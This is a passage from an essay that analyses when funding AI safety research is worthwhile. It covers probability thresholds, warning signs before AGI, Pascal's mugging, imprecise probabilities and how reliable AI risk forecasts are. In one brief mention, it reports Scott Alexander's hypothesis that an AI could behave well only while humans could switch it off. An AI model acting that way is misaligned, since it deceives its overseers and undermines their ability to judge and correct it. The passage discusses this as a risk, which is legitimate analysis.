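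That shows that r can be above zero, but not that it is large. Identifying a problem early helps only if later researchers would have missed it or taken too long to solve it. Still, the work can be worth funding even if it has only a 50 per cent chance of being any use. If r is 1 in 5,000 when the research helps and zero when it does not, the average is 1 in 10,000, which puts the threshold for the $100 million programme back at 1 per cent.

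### An Englishman in 1780

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who was sympathetic to work on AI risk, raised a broader doubt about r in a talk to effective altruists in London. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) accepted that AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution had, but asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialisation go well for people today. The Englishman could probably have done very little, and the same seems true of people in the early days of the wheel, steel and electricity. A technology can have enormous effects even if the people who work on it early have little influence over those effects.

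Garfinkel then considered three ways work on AI might still have a lasting effect. First, competition over AI might increase the risk of a great-power war, but hardly anyone had studied by how much, and many wars do not change the very long run. Second, early decisions about AI might become permanent, but he could find few decisions, apart from the major religions, that had lasted for centuries, and people in the past would have struggled to know which ones to make permanent. Third, a powerful system might cause an irreversible accident. Garfinkel complained that the published arguments for this relied on toy scenarios about a single AI whose abilities suddenly leapt ahead, and that most of these arguments predated the rise of deep learning. He thought *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and others, described the engineering difficulties most clearly, but those difficulties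 are far removed from the end of civilisation.

When an audience member asked about Ng, Garfinkel said he did not find the argument from timing compelling. He thought nobody could be very confident about AI timelines, and that it would be hard to put the chance of something interesting happening within 30 years below about 1 per cent. He therefore accepted something like Karnofsky's firm minimum, over a slightly longer period, but still doubted that anyone could do much with it.

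Another questioner suggested that AI was different from steam engines because it can solve problems by itself. Garfinkel agreed that humans might eventually hand over so much responsibility to machines that they could not take it back. But he didn't expect this soon, and he doubted that anyone today could influence a handover that was a thousand years away. His low r therefore depends partly on his view of timing. If the handover had a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years, people alive today might be the ones handling it, and the comparison with 1780 would be much less discouraging.

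Two commenters in the online discussion of the talk gave reasons to expect a higher r than in 1780. One pointed out that nothing about the industrial revolution seemed likely to kill everybody by accident, whereas AI might, and that safety research could make this less likely. The other argued that there is only one workable shape for a wheel but many ways to build a powerful AI, so early choices could affect which kind people end up using. Neither measured r, and the first assumed that safety research works, which is what Garfinkel wanted someone to show.

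*Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* gave one reason the question was hard to settle. Critics such as Ng thought the case for AI risk was so obviously wrong that it wasn't worth refuting carefully. As a result, neither side had produced a detailed argument about r that the other had tested.

Garfinkel still supported the work. No other way of influencing the distant future had a decisive argument behind it either, and by his count fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on AI safety or governance with long-term effects in mind. He told 80,000 Hours (2020) that he favoured expanding AI safety as a field. He objected to how much people were willing to commit on the basis of the published arguments. By Garfinkel's account, only about 5 per cent of Open Philanthropy's grants went to AI risk in 2018, so people could agree that the field should grow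 and still disagree about how much.

### When waiting is better

Someone can accept that safety work would help and still prefer to do it later. AI researchers in ten years will know more about what they are building, and money spent now on the wrong problem can't be recovered. Waiting is the better choice if a clear sign will appear early enough before AGI to leave time to prepare. If preparation takes 15 years, a sign five years before AGI would not help much.

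To see how much this matters, let w be the chance that, if AI does arrive early, a clear sign comes at least one lead time beforehand. Assume for simplicity that work done after the sign is as effective and costs as much as work done now, and that there are no false alarms. Leave out the value of the work if AI comes later. Acting now is worth p × r × V − C on average. Waiting is worth p × w × (r × V − C), because the funder pays only if the sign appears. Acting now is better when

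p > C / ( (1 − w) × r × V + w × C )

For the $100 million programme with an r of 1 in 10,000, this gives the following thresholds.

| Chance of a sign in time (w) | Threshold for acting now |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |

A 50 per cent chance of a timely warning barely changes the decision. Someone who is 90 per cent confident of getting one has a threshold for starting work now that is just below Karnofsky's 10 per cent, and someone who is 99 per cent confident should wait unless AGI is more likely than not to arrive early. A warning system would therefore be a strong reason for delay only if people were very sure that it worked.

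The assumption that later work is equally effective could be wrong in either direction. Later researchers will have better systems to study, which favours waiting. But Alexander argued that those systems might mislead them, because an AI could behave well only as long as humans could switch it off. He also thought progress from human-level to superhuman AI might take only days or months, leaving almost no time to respond after the first unmistakable sign. Small grants can avoid some of this dilemma, because training a few people now shortens the lead time and so makes a later warning more useful.

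Uncertainty about when AGI will come is not by itself a reason to wait, though it is sometimes taken as one. Someone with no idea of the date doesn't know whether there are 15 years left. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, from Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten, calls the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine" the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy".

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

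In October 2017, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that there would be signs of AGI approaching, but that people would be able to dispute every one of them until AGI existed.

Yudkowsky took the idea of a fire alarm from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which a room slowly filled with smoke while students answered a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent reported it when they were with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky inferred that the students who stayed silent around the actors were afraid of looking foolish. In his view, the main function of a fire alarm is to let everyone know that everyone else knows there may be a fire, so that nobody feels embarrassed about leaving. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but people find it harder to act on.

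His historical cases are about experts who failed to see a technology coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes Russell on Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

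Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were wrong, so the cases can't show how often experts are wrong. He acknowledged that people had also said "fifty years" when the technology really was fifty years away, but argued that the forecast sounds the same either way, because it mostly means the speaker doesn't yet know how to build it. Fermi's case also fits the argument from probabilities. He was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction was impossible, but with a weapon of that size at stake, the remaining 10 per cent would have been ample reason to prepare.

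Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect the same with AI. A technology arrives when the best-informed group can build it, and everyone else knows less than that group. Researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels, but their tools keep improving. He estimated that a graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks about five years earlier. Famous milestones were also hard to interpret. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.

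He also described asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that a robot would not be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that no system would score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best recent result had been 50 to 60 per cent, and within months a system reached about 70 per cent. The prediction had not failed at that point, but the panel had found it so difficult to name something AI could not do within two years that they can't have had much basis for ruling things out over twenty.

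Even a perfect forecaster might get no warning that AGI is near. If you roll a 20-sided die once a year until it shows a 1, the expected wait is 20 years at the start and still 20 years just before the winning roll. Similarly, if AGI depends on an insight that could come in any year, forecasts need not get any shorter as it approaches. But if AGI mainly requires a long series of visible improvements, forecasts should get shorter, and w could be quite high. The essay gives no good reason to rule out the second case.

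Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote the most detailed reply (Grace 2021). She took Yudkowsky to mean that no future development would make it common knowledge that alarm about AGI was socially acceptable, and she argued that people seldom need such a development. They often ignore real fire alarms, and they respond to many dangers gradually, as evidence builds up, discussion spreads and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. If so, the lack of one decisive sign matters less than he supposed. She agreed that people tend to be less cautious about risks when others are watching. The gradual response may also be slow. Governments had weeks of evidence about COVID-19 in early 2020, and many still acted late.

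Another weakness of the essay is that it doesn't distinguish signs that would convince most people from signs that would convince a single funder. An international treaty requires a great many people to agree that AGI is close, but a funder only has to convince itself and can increase its grants while others are still arguing. Yudkowsky's argument therefore implies a very low w for actions that need broad agreement, but not necessarily for a grant-maker who follows the research closely. His best answer is that, once everybody accepts the sign, the work will no longer be neglected and one more funder will add little.

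According to Astral Codex Ten in 2023, GPT-4 "sort of qualifies as an AGI", a kind of system most people had expected to be decades away. As Yudkowsky had predicted, no event had served as an agreed alarm, and people kept arguing about how worried to be. But concern had still spread widely, as Grace's account would suggest.

### Chappell's minimal argument

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) tries to find the least that someone must believe to take AI risk seriously. He starts from the claim that humanity will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, and says reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1 per cent chance that this happens within five years. He adds that nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it, and that people should not neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or of losing control over their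 future. He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions.

Chappell's 1 per cent equals Karnofsky's firm minimum, but it applies to a more demanding event and a period only a quarter as long. His argument also has no premise about r. He partly avoids this problem by leaving open what the precautions should be and by addressing only people who think the subject isn't worth discussing. Investigation takes few resources, so a small r is enough to justify it. The same premises would not justify a halt to AI research without much more argument.

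A commenter called fergusq thought 1 per cent was too high. Superintelligence might arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for a particular decade should start far below 1 per cent and rise only with strong evidence. The commenter saw hardly any such evidence, because language models lacked essential abilities such as noticing what they cannot do and learning it efficiently. The commenter also argued that early success proves little, since Ada Lovelace and Luigi Menabrea were discussing whether Charles Babbage's planned computer could express intelligence in the 1840s, a hundred years before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer.

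Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that follows extraordinary progress, and in which a fair number of experts think it may be close, than in a decade picked at random. He thought that Lovelace and Menabrea could reasonably have given continued rapid progress a small chance while still expecting an obstacle. Raising the chance of superintelligence within a decade from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent requires evidence that is about ten times as likely if superintelligence is less than a decade away as if it is not. Rapid progress towards a wide range of human abilities, after decades without it, could plausibly be that strong. Another commenter, David Mathers, started from a 25 per cent chance over a century, or 2.5 per cent per decade if spread evenly. He cut this fivefold to be cautious and still considered the resulting 0.5 per cent worth worrying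 about.

The objection about priors was hard to defend by the end of 2026, because treating the present decade like any other meant ignoring nearly everything that had happened in the field. But fergusq's second objection would hold even if the chance were 1 per cent. It was that companies, universities and governments were already spending heavily on AI safety, so the area was no longer neglected, and that nobody could usefully study a technology that did not exist yet. Ng had made a similar argument eleven years earlier. Chappell answered that he did not know enough about safety research to comment.

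## How firm and how large the probability has to be

The threshold formula gives a 10 per cent probability the same weight whether it comes from a century of records or a quick guess. It also lets a one-in-a-billion chance justify almost any expense if the possible loss is large enough. Karnofsky had complained about both problems for years before he gave a figure for transformative AI. So when he gave one in 2016, he also stated how firm it was and explained why his argument did not depend on a tiny probability of an enormous outcome.

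### What a thorough investigation would find

Karnofsky was fairly confident that a "maximally thorough investigation" would put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1 per cent or more. Working out what this implies for the estimate he should have held in 2016 requires a rule that connects present probabilities to later ones.

A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after investigating, weighted by how likely they are to end up holding each one. Joe Carlsmith, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, illustrated this in a 2023 essay. Suppose you are 80 per cent sure that a future AI model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, you will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 per cent, and if it isn't, at 10 per cent. Your estimate today should be 42 per cent. If you say 10 per cent because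 the model is years away and doesn't feel real yet, you are ignoring your own expectation that it will probably be frighteningly capable.

You can predict which way your confidence will probably move. Someone who is 99 per cent sure who won an election should expect to be slightly surer after reading the newspaper. The small chance of becoming much less sure balances this out.

Karnofsky attached no numbers to "fairly" and "highly" confident. Suppose he meant 70 per cent and 95 per cent. There is then a 70 per cent chance that the investigation gives 10 per cent or more, a 25 per cent chance that it gives something between 1 and 10, and a 5 per cent chance that it gives less than 1. If every result is as low as it can be, the average is

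0.70 × 10% + 0.25 × 1% + 0.05 × 0% = 7.25%

The two floors therefore guarantee an estimate of only about 7 per cent. Karnofsky also wrote that his best guess was at least 10 per cent, so some possible results must lie above the floors. If the results in the middle group are all 1 per cent, those in the top group must average about 14 per cent. That is easy to believe, since an investigation that supported the hypothesis might well lead to an estimate of 20 or 30 per cent. But a funder with a threshold of 9 per cent, such as the one who was 90 per cent sure of a timely warning, could not rely on the floors alone.

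The same rule limits how low a sceptic's probability can be. Carlsmith points out that you should never see more than a 1 in 10 chance that your probability will later grow tenfold. A sceptic who says 1 per cent, but admits an even chance that a proper look at the evidence would take them to 10, should already be at 5 per cent or more. Carlsmith caught himself in a similar mistake. He had published a 5 per cent estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, along with a 65 per cent chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied that, on seeing such systems, he would feel about 92 per cent sure that there would be no catastrophe, and he realised that he did not expect to feel that confident.

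Karnofsky's confidence that a "maximally thorough" investigation would report at least 10 per cent depends on how much such an investigation could discover. If the investigators could see the future, they would report either 0 or 100 per cent, and someone whose estimate was 10 per cent should expect a result of at least 10 only one time in ten. His confidence makes sense only if the best investigation possible in 2016 would have left the question mostly open. He believed it would, because he thought the arrival of transformative AI had much in common with events that are "nearly impossible to forecast", and his estimate was firm partly because further investigation could reveal so little.

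### When firmness changes the decision

If a funder has to decide now and can't revise the decision, the firmness of the probability makes no difference to expected value, but it matters when the funder can investigate first.

The $100 million programme from the threshold examples prevents an average loss of $10 billion if AI arrives early. One funder is certain that further study would confirm a 10 per cent chance of early arrival. Another thinks further study has a 20 per cent chance of raising the estimate to 50 per cent and an 80 per cent chance of lowering it to zero. Both should put the chance at 10 per cent today, and both expect a net gain of $900 million from acting at once. If delay does no harm, investigating first would gain the first funder nothing, but it would save the second $80 million on average, because there is an 80 per cent chance of finding that the $100 million programme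 is unnecessary.

The difference is larger when the threshold is close to the estimate. If the programme had the same effect but cost $1.5 billion, its threshold would be 15 per cent. The certain funder should turn it down, but the uncertain one should pay for the study, because there is a 20 per cent chance of finding that the programme is worth more than three times its cost.

Karnofsky thought his best guess was very unlikely to fall below 10 per cent without much more investigation, and that new evidence would take at least 6 to 12 months to push it that low. If he was right, delaying the first grants to firm up the estimate would have gained little.

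### Risk and uncertainty

Karnofsky thought the firmness of a probability should count for more. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), he compared two ways of winning $100. He wins the first if a fair coin lands heads, and the second if a business he knows very little about goes public, a chance he guesses at 60 per cent and lowers to 50 to be safe. Both have an expected value of $50, but he considered the business a less firm basis for acting. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight had similarly distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot.

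In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known argument that this distinction affects people's choices. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather win a prize for drawing red than for drawing black, but they would also rather win it for "black or yellow" than for "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if they think black is less likely than red, and the second only if they think it is more likely, so no single probability for black fits both. People seem to avoid bets whose odds they don't know.

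A person with an imprecise probability holds a range, such as 1 to 30 per cent for AI arriving early, and declines to pick a number within it. Some philosophers regard this as a mistake, while others think it can be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among the four major challenges to expected utility theory, the theory that people should choose whatever has the best average result.

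A range of probabilities is enough to decide whether to fund a programme if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. If the threshold falls inside the range, the funder needs another rule, and "be cautious" is too vague because it could mean avoiding waste or avoiding catastrophe. Suppose a programme costs $2 billion and prevents an average loss of $10 billion if AI arrives early, so its threshold is 20 per cent. Suppose also that the best guess for the probability of early AI is 10 per cent and the range extends up to 30 per cent. A funder who maximises expected value would reject the programme, as would one who guards against waste by insisting that it pay for itself at every probability in the range. A funder who wants to make the worst case for the world less bad would accept it, because at 30 per cent the programme prevents $3 billion of expected loss.

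### Planning without agreed probabilities

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, developed a way to plan for such cases. Their book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) is about deep uncertainty, in which the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works or which probabilities to use. In their method, robust decision making, analysts simulate a plan in a very large number of possible futures, find the ones in which it fails badly, and revise it. They look for a plan that does tolerably well in almost every future, even if it is not the best in any of them.

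Regret is one measure of failure. It is the gap between what an option achieves in some future and what the best option would have achieved in that future. Besides the $100 million programme, the table includes a very large one that costs $8 billion and prevents an average loss of $25 billion if AI arrives early.

| Option | Net gain if AI arrives early | Net gain if it does not | Largest regret |
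|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 0 | $17 billion |
| Small programme ($100 million) | $9.9 billion | −$0.1 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Very large programme ($8 billion) | $17 billion | −$8 billion | $8 billion |

Someone maximising expected value would choose no programme if the chance of early arrival were below 1 per cent, the small programme if it were between 1 and about 53 per cent, and the very large one if it were higher. Someone minimising their maximum regret, a much cruder rule than RAND's full method, would choose the small programme without needing a probability. A sceptic who put the chance at 0.5 per cent and an enthusiast who put it at 60 per cent could therefore agree on the small programme, though each would be rejecting the option with the highest expected value on their own forecast. Karnofsky, who put the chance at 10 per cent, would have chosen the small programme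 under either rule.

The crude rule ignores how unlikely a future is, so it favours extravagant spending when the stakes grow. If the possible loss doubles, the very large programme has the smallest maximum regret, although it still loses $3 billion on average at a 10 per cent chance of early arrival. Analysts must also decide which futures are plausible enough to include, so they still have to judge probabilities. They can also work out how likely early AI would have to be for a different plan to become better, and that likelihood is a probability threshold.

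### When the stakes are vast

All these examples put the possible loss at $100 trillion. Someone who also counts the people who would never live if humanity died out might put it a million times higher. That would lower the threshold for the $100 million programme from 1 per cent to one in 100 million, which Karnofsky could have passed without investigating anything. A programme a million times less effective would have a threshold of 1 per cent, and it would pass too. A funder could no longer use the calculation to decide which projects to turn down, except by comparing guesses about effectiveness that might each be wrong by a factor of thousands.

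Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, follows this reasoning to its conclusion. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value tomorrow. Pascal refuses because he thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would keep such a promise. The chance would be much lower if the man promised 2,000 times the value, since he probably doesn't have the money. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, and the wallet is worth only one to Pascal, so he hands the wallet over.

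Pascal's first reply suggests that he could escape the conclusion by lowering the probability at least as fast as the promised reward grows, but he would need a reason for it to keep falling that fast. Bostrom's example also involves only finite rewards, unlike Pascal's wager about God, so the strange mathematics of infinity can't explain the result. Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" for a form of reasoning he rejected.

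*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives a version of Pascal's mugging that doesn't rely on magic. The mugger asks for a pint of beer, appealing to plausible facts about humanity's long future and the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect it. The stakes are huge, much like those in arguments about extinction.

### Karnofsky's earlier use of the mugging

Karnofsky had used this comparison against donations for AI risk. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he mentioned people who say that charities working against extinction must be the best because "any imaginable probability of success" is enough. He answered that a rough estimate should count for less than a careful one. Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5, and he thought donors should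 treat charities the same way.

Dario Amodei, later one of his advisers on AI timelines, worked out the mathematics for him. Suppose experience tells you that the value of your actions follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody now claims that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. If you weight each figure by how precise it is, the action's expected value is

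X / (X² + 1)

Beyond a certain point, larger promises give less reason to pay the mugger. A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001.

This explains very well why the mugger should get nothing, but it depends on the bell curve, which treats an action 10 standard deviations better than normal as practically impossible. Someone who thinks a few causes are thousands of times more important than most will not start from that curve. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* defends work on extinction risks in a long reply to Karnofsky. In 2014, Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion with curves that give extreme values more probability, provided that the estimate could be wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude.

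In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), about the organisation that later became MIRI, Holden Karnofsky called its supporters' argument from an infinitesimal chance of success a form of Pascal's mugging. He also said it was unclear whether AGI was close enough to matter, but timing was not one of his main objections, and he would have found the institute's case strong if he had only had doubts of that sort. He already thought work on global catastrophes was promising when MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) recorded his view that many arguments for it were "right for the wrong reasons".

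He also had no objection to small probabilities as such. In 2014 he wrote that he would like to be someone who happily pays $1 for a reliable 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but pays nothing to a stranger in the street who merely claims to offer this. He rejected arguments that moved from ignorance to certainty, in which people said they were not confident enough to put the chance of some claim below one in a million, then multiplied one in a million by 10^50 future lives and concluded that the charity was overwhelmingly valuable. People can't give every such claim at least a one-in-a-million chance, because there are easily more than a million claims of which only one can be true, and their probabilities would add up to more than 100 per cent.

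### Why he thought the 2016 claim was different

Karnofsky acknowledged the resemblance between his new argument and the ones he had criticised, and gave four reasons for treating it differently:

- Open Philanthropy had put a great deal of effort into the question and had tried essentially every available angle.
- Its investigation could have led him to a figure below 10 per cent, and it had not.
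- He felt able to tell probabilities of this size apart, and gave 5 per cent or less to other developments that sounded about as likely.
- He thought his best guess was very unlikely to fall below 10 per cent without a lot of new information.

The effort alone proves little, since searching poor evidence for longer doesn't improve it. The size of the probability matters most. At 10 per cent, early AI is a quadrillion times more likely than the mugger's promise, and even at the firm minimum of 1 per cent it is 100 trillion times more likely. If the possible loss is $100 trillion, the $100 million programme at least breaks even at those odds, so its supporters don't need to include future generations in the calculation.

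But all four reasons concern the chance that transformative AI arrives, not the chance that a grant helps. Even with a 10 per cent chance of early arrival, the programme has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. For the two researchers in the earlier table, the chance was 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky had studied these reductions in risk much less carefully than timelines, so a critic could accept the 10 per cent and still think the rest of the argument somewhat resembles Pascal's mugging.

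*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* compares probabilities such as 1 in 100,000 with the risks handled in aviation and civil engineering. Buildings may collapse about once per million years of a structure's life, because engineers worked to make collapses that rare, and pilots practise for emergencies they will probably never meet. Nobody considers these precautions a case of Pascal's mugging. The comparison shows that a small chance of preventing a disaster can be an ordinary reason to act. It supports AI safety work less than it seems to, because engineers, unlike AI safety researchers, have long records of accidents and know fairly well which precautions work.

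### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers would block the mugging by ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this idea in the early eighteenth century. The naturalist Buffon later suggested a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Nicholas Smith (2014) argued that in any decision there is some probability so small that a rational person need not consider outcomes below it. Bradley Monton (2019) argued that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however large the stakes, because those who always maximise expected utility can end up ruined for no good reason.

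Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that maximising expected utility can lead to strange choices when probabilities are tiny. In one example, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss that will produce a vast number of happy planets if it lands heads and fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth if it lands tails. Satan will repeat the offer up to 20 million times, but the chance that the coin ever lands heads is smaller than 1 in a googolplex. Pascal keeps accepting because he maximises expected utility.

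A cut-off at Buffon's level would have no effect on the 10 per cent chance of early AI, but it would reduce the value of the $100 million programme to nothing, since 1 in 100,000 is below the cut-off. Anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities therefore has to say which probability the cut-off applies to, and whether it is one funder's or the whole group's. If 1,000 funders each have a separate 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, together they have about a 1 in 100 chance, but each would ignore their own share and nobody would act. Kosonen considers whether people should judge such choices by what the whole group can achieve, which has problems of its own.

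In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) lists other problems with ignoring unlikely outcomes. People who do so become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same odds. Under Buffon's cut-off, a company would have no reason to spend even a dollar more on an AI design with a 1 in a billion chance of killing everybody than on one with a 1 in 20,000 chance.

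Kosonen's most difficult objection is a money pump, a series of trades that each look good but together guarantee a loss. Suppose a funder ignores chances below 1 in 50,000 and has already paid for the $100 million programme. For a fee of $1, a trader offers to replace it with $1,000, payable only if AI arrives early. The programme's chance of preventing a catastrophe is currently 1 in 100,000, which the funder counts as zero, so they accept. If AI then turns out to be arriving early, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000, which the funder can't ignore, so they give back the $1,000 and pay another dollar to recover the programme. They lose $2 if AI arrives early and $1 if it doesn't, and gain nothing in either case. A funder could avoid this by choosing a whole plan in advance and sticking to it, but would then sometimes have to act against their preferences at the time.

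One refinement, called tail discounting, ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends. This is better than ignoring every unlikely outcome, because in a lottery with a million equally likely prizes, every outcome is unlikely. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind either gives verdicts as extreme as those it was meant to avoid, or leads people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

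The main alternative is to cap how much any outcome can matter, which stops the threshold from falling to zero. Kosonen shows that if people also measure the good of a population by adding up everyone's welfare, a cap can lead them to choose an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody. *Expected Value Fanaticism* surveys these responses and several others. Kosonen concludes that any solution requires giving up some principle of rationality that seems compelling.

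Karnofsky did not have to settle this debate, because the case for the programme holds with a 10 per cent chance and a loss of $100 trillion, as long as any probability cut-off it uses is below 1 in 100,000. A funder whose case holds only if the loss is a million times larger would have to take a side.

### Too unreliable for governments

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject a different step, which is basing a law on an expert's probability. Their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, concerns the probability that AI causes human extinction, not the probability that advanced AI arrives. They argue that a forecaster can justify such a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a trusted theory, or citing a good forecasting record.

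Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids quite well, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often a large one will happen and how much damage it would do. Nobody has observed anything like a loss of control over superintelligent AI, and there is no comparable theory of it, so estimates of that risk rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster, chosen for skill in forecasting, put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

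A forecaster's good record doesn't help much either, because it is weak evidence of how well they judge very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that they never go below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster. This is a serious problem for anyone who has to decide whether a probability is 1 per cent or one in a million.

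The problem is less serious for a figure like Karnofsky's 10 per cent. If 100 unrelated events each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance that no more than one happens is about 1 in 3,000, so a forecaster's record would soon show habitual exaggeration. But Karnofsky had no such record for technologies 20 years away. Narayanan and Kapoor are also more favourable to forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects than to forecasts of extinction. They warn, though, that vague definitions can make even forecasts of abilities and effects useless, and the term "transformative AI" was also vague.

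Whether disagreement by a factor of a hundred makes the numbers useless depends on what they are used for. If the $100 million programme removes one five-hundredth of the risk of extinction, and extinction counts as a loss of $100 trillion, the programme is worth its cost when that risk is above 0.05 per cent. Both medians are well above this. If a worldwide halt to AI research cost $5 trillion, it would be worth its cost only when the risk was above 5 per cent, even if it removed the risk entirely. Both medians are below that, but the highest quarter of the experts' estimates are above it, so the unreliability of the numbers matters much more for the halt.

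Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and a 10 per cent probability that rests on private conversations with six researchers is such a belief. But they do not object to private decision-makers using forecasts, and Open Philanthropy was deciding how to spend a donor's money. If Karnofsky had used the same figure to ask for a ban, he would have needed a better public argument.

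Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk were high. The reader also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the danger if nobody could estimate that danger. Their answer, that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people, is incomplete. The principle is reasonable for a liberal state, but it doesn't make leaving AI unrestricted any safer.

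### Uncertainty is not safety

A year earlier, Scott Alexander had criticized the opposite error in the Astral Codex Ten post that named the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody could foresee the effects of AI either, and that people should therefore "take the plunge". Cowen called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine.

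Alexander could not find a version of this argument that worked. If astronomers saw an alien ship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, people would not know what was going to happen, but they would not conclude that they were safe. Listing "the aliens kill everyone" as one of a hundred possible outcomes would not make its probability 1 per cent, because the outcomes aren't equally likely. Past cases don't settle the matter either. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, which suggests a risk near zero, but by his count a more intelligent species of early human has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent.

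His most practical example comes from early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, and some of them treated the lack of a study as a reason not to take precautions. Similarly, saying that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive gives no reason to put the chance of its arriving within 20 years below 10 per cent. A government that does nothing because the date is unpredictable is still relying on a low estimate of that chance.

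Alexander then errs in the opposite direction by writing that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. By that rule, AGI would have a 50 per cent chance of first arriving in each of three periods: 2016 to 2036, 2036 to 2056, and 2056 to 2076. Those probabilities add up to 150 per cent, although AGI can first arrive in only one of the periods. Karnofsky had made the same complaint in 2014 about people who refuse to assign probabilities below one in a million. Ignorance alone does not justify any particular probability, high or low, so someone defending 10 per cent, or 1 per cent, has to use evidence about AI.

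## Whether early arrival deserves extra weight

Someone who accepts a 10 per cent chance of AGI within 20 years still thinks it will probably come later, if it comes at all. If they decide to work on AI risk, they have to choose which arrival dates to prepare for. If they go by probability alone, they will put most of their effort into later dates. Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked on how to make this choice in 2014 and 2015.

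### Ord's reasons for leaving research until later

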